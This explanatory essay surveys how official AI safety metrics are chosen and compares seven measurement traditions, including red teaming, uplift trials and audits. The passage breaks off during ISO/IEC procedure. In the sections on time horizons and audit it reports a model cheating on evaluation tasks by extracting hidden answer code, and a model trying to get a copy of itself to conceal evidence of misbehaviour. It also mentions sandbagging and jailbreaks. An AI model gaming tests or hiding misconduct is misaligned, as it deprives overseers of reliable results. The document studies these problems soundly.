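# How official metrics for AI safety are chosen among rival ways of measuring

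## What an official metric is and who can make one

Developers, governments and outside researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety before and after release. They check, for example, whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon or how much it helps someone plan a cyberattack, and they usually report the result as a number. A measure of this kind becomes an official metric when a recognised body, such as a standards organisation, a public institute or a legislature, prescribes or recommends it for a stated purpose. The purpose may be to decide which services a company can offer, to compare products in public procurement, or to let laboratories report their results in the same form.

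A body choosing an official metric has many candidates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The benchmarks cover different harms and count them in different ways. A body that makes one of them official therefore settles questions on which specialists still disagree, sometimes without noticing.

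### From construct to threshold

A metric is a number that evaluators compute from test results to represent a property that people want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. That property is called the construct. The protocol is the full procedure that produces the number: the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the scoring and the repetitions. A threshold is the value of the metric that triggers a consequence, such as a duty, a label or a refusal.

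*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) works through the early part of this chain for one construct, the amount of demeaning text in a chatbot's output. The analyst first has to say which social groups count and which patterns of language demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The analyst then decides whether sociolinguists, members of those groups or hired crowdworkers will mark up the answers, what guidelines they will follow, and how to add up the marks. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two stages apart because people with no training in machine learning can argue about the definition, which is hard for them to do if it exists only inside the scoring code.

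China has made official choices at every link. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, takes the safety of generated content as its construct and defines it as the absence of 31 listed types of risk. The metric is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31. An appendix gives the test method, and the threshold is 90 percent. The list is as much political as technical. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from a research centre at Georgetown University, connects China's generative AI standards with its leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A government with other concerns could measure something quite different by changing the list, even if it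 kept the qualified rate and the 90 percent threshold.

Official choices elsewhere often cover only part of the chain. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, is mostly guidance about protocols. Evaluators define their own construct and pick an existing benchmark. The guidance then covers how to prompt the model, how to keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning, and what to record. It sets no threshold because it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. But the choice of protocol can also affect which constructs get measured. The Network acknowledges that scoring answers by machine favours constructs that a machine can score.

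### Validity and reproducibility

Whether a metric deserves official status depends partly on its validity and its reproducibility, which people easily confuse. A metric is valid to the extent that it reflects what it is meant to measure (construct validity) and its results hold outside the test (external validity). It is reproducible to the extent that different laboratories get the same result with the same protocol.

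A metric can easily be reproducible without being valid. For example, a script might search a model's answers for phrases like "I can't help with that" and count every hit as a safe answer. Two laboratories that run it on the same answers will get identical scores. But a model may refuse in other words, or open with a refusal and then supply the harmful instructions, and a model that refuses every question scores perfectly. The Chinese qualified rate shares this last weakness when used alone, which is presumably why the standard also requires services to answer any question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to induce illegal content. Yu and colleagues raise the broader objection to such proxies that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

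Conversely, panels of experienced biologists could each question a model for a day and judge how much it would help a novice. The average over many panels might closely track the model's true helpfulness even though any two panels disagree. But this disagreement limits how closely any one panel's scores can track it. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with the underlying trait cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat of itself. If the scores of two comparable panels correlate at 0.49, neither can correlate with the model's true helpfulness above 0.7.

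Even automated tests can give different results when everyone uses the same questions. The Network warns evaluators that a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that is supposed to remove random choice between words, because of factors such as how a provider processes requests in batches. Different providers may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A reproducible protocol has to specify these conditions as well as the questions.

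Showing that a metric is valid requires evidence from outside its scoring procedure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds: whether the test covers the whole construct or just the part that is easy to measure, whether scores agree with some external criterion, and whether they correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. AI researchers have collected little of this evidence. HELM Safety, which Kaiyom and colleagues introduced in 2024, reports a single mean over five benchmarks, which readers commonly take as a measurement of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether the items in one of those benchmarks, HarmBench, measure any single trait. The problem extends well beyond safety tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring patterns that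 undermine validity.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

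### The same answers, two winners

Suppose two systems each face 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten hazard categories. System A gives two unsafe answers in every category. System B gives 15 in one category and none in the other nine.

| | Unsafe answers | Average over all prompts | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% | 2% |
| System B | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% | 15% |

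B does better on average, but A does better when each is judged by its worst category. Both results are correct, and the prompts, the answers and the scoring of each answer are identical in both columns, so whoever chooses the metric decides which ranks higher. The Network advises evaluators to use mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. That is sensible, but people can still disagree about what the evaluation is for.

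A threshold can change the outcome again. Both systems pass if a regulator requires 90 percent clean answers over the whole test, but B fails if the regulator requires 90 percent in every category, because it scored 85 percent in one.

The average also treats all ten kinds of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose to correct for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. If the correction is applied here to unsafe answers instead of non-refusals, A stays at 2 percent whatever the mix of requests, while B's rate is 15 percent times the share of requests in its weak category. B is safer only if that share is below two fifteenths, or about 13 percent. In the test it is 10 percent, because the test's designers chose to write the same number of prompts for each category. Accounting for severity would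 complicate the comparison further, since 15 insults and 15 workable bomb recipes count the same in both columns. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

The two measures also differ in reproducibility. If the observed rates are the systems' true rates and a second laboratory draws fresh prompts of the same kind, it will find A ahead of B on the average rate about one time in six by chance. On the worst category, the order will almost never change. But the worst-category figure is skewed by chance because it takes the worst of ten noisy results, so A would typically show 4 or 5 percent on a rerun instead of 2.

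### Who can make a measure official

In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010), the sociologists Timmermans and Epstein describe standardization as creating uniformity across time and space through agreed rules. They sort standards by whether they set the features of a product, the meaning of terms, the steps of a procedure or the outcome a performance must reach. The last three correspond roughly to construct, protocol and threshold, and they tend to come from different bodies with very different powers.

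Formal standards bodies issue technical standards through a published procedure, in which committees negotiate drafts and approve them under set voting rules. Two of the main international bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC play a similar role in Europe. A standard is not binding on its own, but it gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it. Schiff (2026) observes in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that a voluntary standard can then become mandatory in practice. In the EU's formal version of this, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duty in question. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission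 has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

Many of these documents contain no safety score. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes how an organisation works, and a company can conform to it without its product achieving any particular result. The ISO/IEC reports on robustness testing and on bias deal more directly with performance, but Schiff finds that such documents often set no precise numerical thresholds.

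Public institutes have a different sort of authority, since no company has to follow the guidance issued by NIST, the national AI safety and security institutes or their joint network. NIST describes its January draft as a basis for voluntary adoption. Its later draft on testing and evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a method for each organisation to build its own assessment. Such guidance can still matter a good deal, because evaluators who lack an in-house method may adopt it, and procurement officers, whom NIST names among the people it wants to hear from, can turn a recommendation into a condition of sale.

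A legislature can bind everyone in its territory and punish those who disobey, as happened with the metric system. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) recounts how revolutionary France wrote the system into law in 1795, sent physical standards to the municipalities, hired inspectors and imposed penalties. India adopted metric units in 1956 and made them mandatory by 1962. But legislators seldom want to settle technical details themselves. Schiff cites a study which found that more than 99 percent of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. The Chinese 90 percent figure is an intermediate case. Two administrative bodies issued it in a technical document, which gets its force from an administrative procedure because it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

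Other measures start without public authority. A de facto standard is one that most people use although no recognised body has prescribed it. Video recording gained one through the competition between JVC's VHS and Sony's Betamax formats in the late 1970s. Industry groups can also agree on a standard and get their members to adopt it, as two US railway associations did with track gauge in 1886. Membership rules or commercial pressure may bind participants, but outsiders are free to refuse the standard. Timmermans and Epstein recount that the forest industry disliked the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier that the World Wildlife Fund helped to found, and created competing organisations.

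A measure can also become a de facto standard by being built into widely used software. Statistical significance testing spread through sociology largely because programmers had built it into the standard packages. Something similar could happen with AI tests, since the evaluation programs Inspect and Moonshot come with many public benchmarks already installed, and the Network points new evaluators towards both. Once evaluators routinely use a consortium's benchmark for this reason, it is a natural candidate for a formal body to endorse. A de facto standard can therefore become a formal one without any change in its validity.

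### Negotiated first, then maintained

A measure can become official without being the best one available. According to Timmermans and Epstein, a standard may represent the lowest common denominator of the options, the wishes of the strongest party, a bargain among some or all of those involved, or what most of them were already doing. They add that the public to whom standards apply usually has no direct representation in the drafting. The drafting organisations listed in the Chinese standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state institutes, so companies helped write the 90 percent test that their own products face. Their presence alone is not evidence that the threshold is lenient, because they also had knowledge that the state needed.

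Even the most basic units need upkeep after they are adopted. Timmermans and Epstein give the example of the volt. To keep laboratories in agreement about it, technicians carried reference cells by hand between them, never tipping certain types more than 45 degrees. They then let each cell settle in a temperature-controlled oil bath for up to four weeks before trusting its readings. The volt's authority depended on this work as well as on the agreement that defined it.

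Political support needs renewing too. French artisans and shopkeepers went on using the old units, and in 1812 Napoleon allowed traditional measures back alongside the metric ones. The state made metric units mandatory again only in 1840, 45 years after the original law. Formal compliance also does not show that a standard has changed anything. In 2006, more than 775,000 firms worldwide held certificates for ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards, but many Japanese companies among them paid for the audit as marketing and did not change their management. CSET considers it unclear how far companies rushing to develop new models will follow China's rules for generative AI.

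## The rival ways of measuring AI safety

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot makes biological attacks easier could give it a virology exam, pay people to trick it into giving dangerous advice, watch novices use it in a laboratory, or inspect the developer's safeguards. These approaches come from different measurement traditions, which are communities with their own instruments, units, training and rules of evidence. Competent evaluators from two traditions can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A body that makes one tradition's measure official will therefore miss what that tradition overlooks.

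### Automated benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers mostly measure AI systems with automated benchmarks, which software can score without a person judging each answer. The practice came from computer science, and government-run test campaigns for speech and language technology strengthened it. Researchers score ability by accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer, and conduct usually by violation rate, the share of answers that are unsafe. The industry benchmark AILuminate bases its grades on violation rates.

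Researchers in this tradition trust a result when the test has many items, every model is tested under the same conditions and others can rerun the code. If a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the true rate for prompts of this kind probably lies between about 1 and 3 percent. That range accounts for chance variation among similar prompts, but not for the possibility that real users ask for something else or spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

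*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking. The criticisms range from poorly documented data to scores that developers have gamed, and two are especially serious for safety tests. A developer can hide a model's dangerous ability by programming the model to underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise with general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. The review started from well-cited critiques and followed their citations, so it is a good catalogue of faults but can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

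Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that EU law already gives benchmarks a large role. Under the AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. For now, though, the EU identifies such models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

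Some automated measures use no questions and answers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(q) over a text the model has not seen, where q is the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. Lower values mean better prediction. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but raises two objections. Developers cut text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Most of the progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages, so the two models differ little on OpenAI's own graph, and a regulator relying on perplexity would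 have missed most of what changed.

### Psychometrics and measurement theory

Educational testers and psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe, such as mathematical ability or depression. They first define the construct, as Wallach and colleagues recommend for AI, and then check how well the test measures it. They collect many respondents' answers to many items and use them to estimate each respondent's position on the underlying trait, with a margin of error. They also learn which items help to locate people on that trait.

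Much of this work uses item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as a set of techniques for learning ability and difficulty together. In a common version, the probability P that a respondent passes an item follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. When ability is one unit higher and a is 1, it is 73 percent.

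If 900 of 1,000 safety prompts are so crude that every model refuses them, they raise every model's average score without helping to show which model is safer. An item-response model would show that only the other 100 prompts distinguish between the models. It can also place models on one scale when they have taken different tests, as long as the tests overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in this way. Nguyen and Fithian note that this makes the resulting number harder to interpret, since its units have no meaning outside the index.

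Psychometricians also check whether a test measures something other than what it is named for. The correlation between safety scores and general capability is the kind of result they look for, because a safety test that mostly tracks capability does not measure safety as a distinct property.

The methods have limits when the respondents are AI models. A school examination may have thousands of candidates, while Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI systems to work with, and models from one developer are hardly independent because they often share data and methods. Validation also cannot correct a poor definition. A committee could produce an excellent test of harm as it defines it, but the definition could be so narrow that it leaves out most of what worries the public. Like benchmarks, psychometric methods usually describe how a respondent behaves when nobody is trying to make it fail.

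### Adversarial testing

Security specialists assume that someone is trying to make the system fail. Their red teams, modeled on those used in military exercises and computer security, attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator. To test chatbots, they write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and revise them after each failure, often with software that generates variants. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of targets for which an attack worked. They also accept evidence that a statistician would call anecdotal, since a single working exploit proves that a weakness exists.

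Whether the rate counts attempts or targets makes a large difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 percent and the attacker makes k = 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker gets through about 63 percent of the time. One evaluator could truthfully report a success rate of 1 percent for this model and another 63 percent, so an official metric of this kind means little unless the protocol fixes the number of attempts.

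The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can err in either direction when they are not. Imagine 100 harmful requests, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is again 1 percent, but an attacker who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance. Whenever some requests are easier than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates what repetition achieves. Tests of ability show a similar pattern. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the evaluation non-profit METR, reports that on software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The formula can also understate an attacker's chances, because real attackers learn from each refusal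 and change their approach, so their hundredth attempt may have much better odds than their first. Evaluators therefore need to measure success at several numbers of attempts, since they cannot safely calculate the whole curve from one point.

A red team's failure to break a system is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if its attempts are independent, the team needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A model that only just passes this test could still have a success rate of about 1 percent, and about 63 percent of attackers who each tried 100 times would then succeed at least once. The result also covers only the kinds of attack the team thought of, and a more skilled team may get a different result, so the measure is hard to reproduce. Even a successful attack does not show that anyone could use the output to do harm.

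### Uplift studies

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates the immediate output of an AI system from its second-order effects, the consequences that follow when people use it. Benchmarks measure the output. An uplift study tries to measure one of the effects directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Its design and rules of evidence come from clinical trials. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, register the main outcome in advance and keep the assessors from knowing who was in which group. The result is usually the difference between the two groups' success rates or their ratio, called the risk ratio.

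*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public products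 would have allowed.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a P value of 0.759. Taken alone, this result is no evidence that the models helped.

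The rest of the data, however, mildly favor the group with language models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

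The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them, but the laboratory work turned out to be far harder than they expected. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a regulator based a threshold on this study, the same data would clear these models under a rule that requires no significant uplift, but fail them under a rule that requires the developer to rule out a doubling of success.

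Hong and colleagues chose the language models partly for their strong benchmark scores in biology, where leading systems had outperformed experts, so the modest result shows how far the two traditions can diverge. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial has external-validity problems too. Participants did not have to acquire materials or join the tasks into one continuous process, and the researchers caution against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Publication came six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models. An institute that needs a verdict before each release could hardly run such a trial every time.

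### Task time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a different unit, the length of task at which an AI agent fails half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and an agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own. This unit measures capability, and it is used in safety work on the idea that an AI system able to carry out long projects unaided could do more damage or escape human control more easily.

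Evaluators first pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task and take the geometric mean of their successful times. They then run the agent on the same task, usually six times, and record each run as a success or a failure. Finally they fit a curve for each agent,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the two numbers that the fit determines. P is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2^(α/β). An agent with a horizon of two hours has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours. METR stresses that the agent itself may need much less time, and that the people it times resemble new hires more than employees who already know the project.

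The horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. Setting P to 80 percent gives a horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β were 0.7, that would be about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of about two hours at 80 percent. The two horizons are not separate pieces of evidence. METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limits that the same two fitted numbers produce both, so a change in success on very hard tasks can also move the 80 percent horizon.

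The method is close to item-response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the responses. Outsiders can understand a scale in units of time, but the scale works only as far as human time tracks difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

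The human times are uncertain too. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurements and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that is right, the measure is better suited to tracking the pace of progress than to setting a legal threshold at, say, 40 hours. Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that new studies with human participants cannot keep up with new benchmarks, and proposes predicting human times from model performance.

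An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 exposed a problem with the scoring. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did with those runs:

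| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observes that, at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure the ability to do the work as instructed. But a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that matters for security, and scoring it as a failure hides that. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though it sounds neutral.

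METR considers none of the three figures robust, and any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A body that had written the time horizon into a rule would have had to choose one of the three figures.

The tasks all need success criteria that software can check, which excludes a good deal of real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks at these companies than the projections imply. METR tried to widen the test in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom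 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. One of them, designing new AI evaluations, required the human judges that automatic scoring had made unnecessary, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

### Safety engineering

Engineers who build railway signals or chemical plants want to know how often a system will fail dangerously and how bad the result will be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Both limits are ten times lower at each higher level, reaching 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. For a function that rarely has to act, such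 as an emergency shutdown valve, the standard uses the probability that it fails when needed.

Testing alone cannot confirm such rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in 10⁷ hours, the boundary between levels 2 and 3, engineers would have to run it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. They instead combine failure records for components with an analysis of how faults spread through the design. Software does not wear out at random, so the standard prescribes development methods for it, stricter at higher levels, instead of requiring a measured failure rate. Part of the evidence is therefore about how people developed the software, even though this tradition has the most exact numbers.

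Adaptive opponents are harder to account for in a failure rate. Attackers, unlike the pressure in a boiler, search for inputs that a safeguard misses, and they share what they find. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests an hour and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million. Its rate of 0.01 dangerous failures per hour is already a thousand times the upper limit for level 1. If someone then publishes a prompt that always works and every attacker copies it, the rate rises to 10,000 per hour, although the model has not changed. The failure rate of such a system depends on its attackers as well as its design, so a measured rate can be out of date within hours.

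Safety engineering still offers a way to connect a test result to its consequences, which the other traditions tend to lack. Yu and colleagues try this for copyright. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of jailbreak attempts that asked for protected material. They multiply this rate by the share of real queries that look like jailbreaks (about 1 percent), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2 percent), the 3.65 million queries that a medium-sized platform handles in a year, and a typical damages award of $31,591. The expected liability is about $10,000 a year.

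Yu and colleagues offer this estimate only to illustrate the reasoning, and its inputs make it fragile. They had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share for all jailbreaks, which probably makes the estimate too high. The award they used is an average on a logarithmic scale, but the calculation needs the ordinary average, which would be roughly 13 times as large if awards follow the lognormal distribution that their figures suggest. Still, critics can see and replace each of these assumptions, which they can't do with a bare violation rate.

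### Audit

Auditors examine how an organisation behaves. Their methods come from financial accounting and the inspection of quality-management systems. They draw on records, interviews and access to premises or computer systems, and produce an opinion or a list of findings instead of a score. They give the most weight to evidence they can trace to an original record and confirm from a second source, and they expect to be independent of the people they examine.

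METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests how much more evaluators can learn from inside a company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to staff, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and individual speed differs from company speed. METR weighed evidence as an auditor would, though this was a one-off study of the pace of development and not a check against a standard.

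It also shows a weakness of audit. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access is at the company's discretion and falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the review as robust formal oversight.

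The argument for audits is that they can answer some questions that tests cannot. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which its model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model shows fewer such incidents, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. But audits can share the weakness of management-system standards, since an auditor who looks only at procedures will give a good report to a company that follows them all while building a dangerous model.

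### Ten demands on benchmarks

Benchmarks are the cheapest of these instruments and the easiest to write into a rule, so one might try to keep them and make them more rigorous with methods from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues do this in their January 2026 review. They searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers with safety-related keywords, selected those that introduced a benchmark, and coded them in batches until new papers stopped adding new patterns, at about 160. They continued to 210 to make sure. This method is better for finding recurring faults than for estimating how common they are, and they describe their counts as indicative trends.

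The faults are nonetheless common. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38 percent) explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. A standards body that used one of the other 62 percent would have little to cite if a company asked why that definition of harm should bind it. Of all 210 benchmarks, 79 percent use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only metric, and 68 percent test single exchanges instead of conversations. Most of the benchmarks (170) test for risks that researchers already know and understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen ones.

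The review makes ten recommendations for benchmark designers. On coverage, it recommends that they state which risks they leave out, search for new kinds of failure, and include problems that machine-learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety matters, such as the drop in performance when real data differ from training data. On risk, they should adjust failure rates to reflect real use, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. On measurement, they should define the construct they are measuring and say whose values it reflects, record the exact versions of the model, prompts and scoring, check test prompts against real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it is meant to protect.

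Some of these demands conflict. Laboratories can compare results only if the test stays fixed, but the test has to change to keep up with new harms and community views. Version numbers help, but a regulator must still decide which version counts.

Adjusting for real use also raises the question of whether a safety metric should count how many people use a product, which more rigorous measurement can't settle. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5 percent. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health ministry deciding where to intervene first would want to know the burden, while a school choosing between the two products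 would want to know the rate. A developer might reasonably object to an official safety score that gets worse as its product becomes more popular.

The table compares the seven traditions.

| Tradition | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as good evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Fixed items and a scoring program | Accuracy, or unsafe answers ÷ all answers | Many items, identical conditions, code that others can rerun | Effects on people, long conversations, deliberate underperformance |
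| Psychometrics | Responses of many models to many items | Estimated trait θ, from ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b) | A defined construct and proof that the test reflects it | Poorly chosen definitions, behaviour under attack |
| Adversarial testing | Attacks that testers revise as they go | Attack success rate; 1 − (1 − p)^k for k independent attempts | A working exploit | Attacks nobody tried, whether the output enables harm |
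| Uplift studies | People doing a task with and without AI | Difference or ratio of success rates | Random assignment, an outcome registered in advance, blinded assessors | Small effects on rare successes, expert users, newer models |
| Task time horizons | Agent runs and human completion times | 50% horizon, 2^(α/β) | Measured human times and a consistent trend | Work that software cannot score, the meaning of runs with cheating |
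| Safety engineering | Failure records, design analysis, development methods | Dangerous failures per hour, or probability of failure on demand | A traceable argument from causes to consequences | Opponents who search for weaknesses and share them |
| Audit | Records, interviews, access to systems | An opinion or a list of findings | Original records, a second source, independence | Dangerous models from well-run companies, whatever the company withholds |

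## How a standards committee decides and why it stalls

To become an international standard, a measure from any of these traditions has to go through the same committee procedure as a standard for screws or plugs. ISO and IEC have recently tightened that procedure. ISO (2026) wrote to its members that one common rulebook would replace the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and their joint committee from 5 October 2026. The rules don't favour any way of measuring, but they give some participants much more influence than others, often at points where nobody votes on the metric itself.

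### From proposal to publication

Suppose a national standards body wants an official metric for how often chatbots give dangerous answers. It favours the violation rate on a fixed set of single prompts. Specialists in other countries prefer an attack success rate, measured by red teams that revise their attacks over many turns.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), a national body starts the process by filing a new work item proposal. The committee's own secretariat, another committee, the management board and the chief executive can also file one. A company can't file one directly, so it has to work through its national body or a "category A" liaison. This is a non-profit membership organisation, accepted by the committee, that can propose work and comment on drafts but can't vote.

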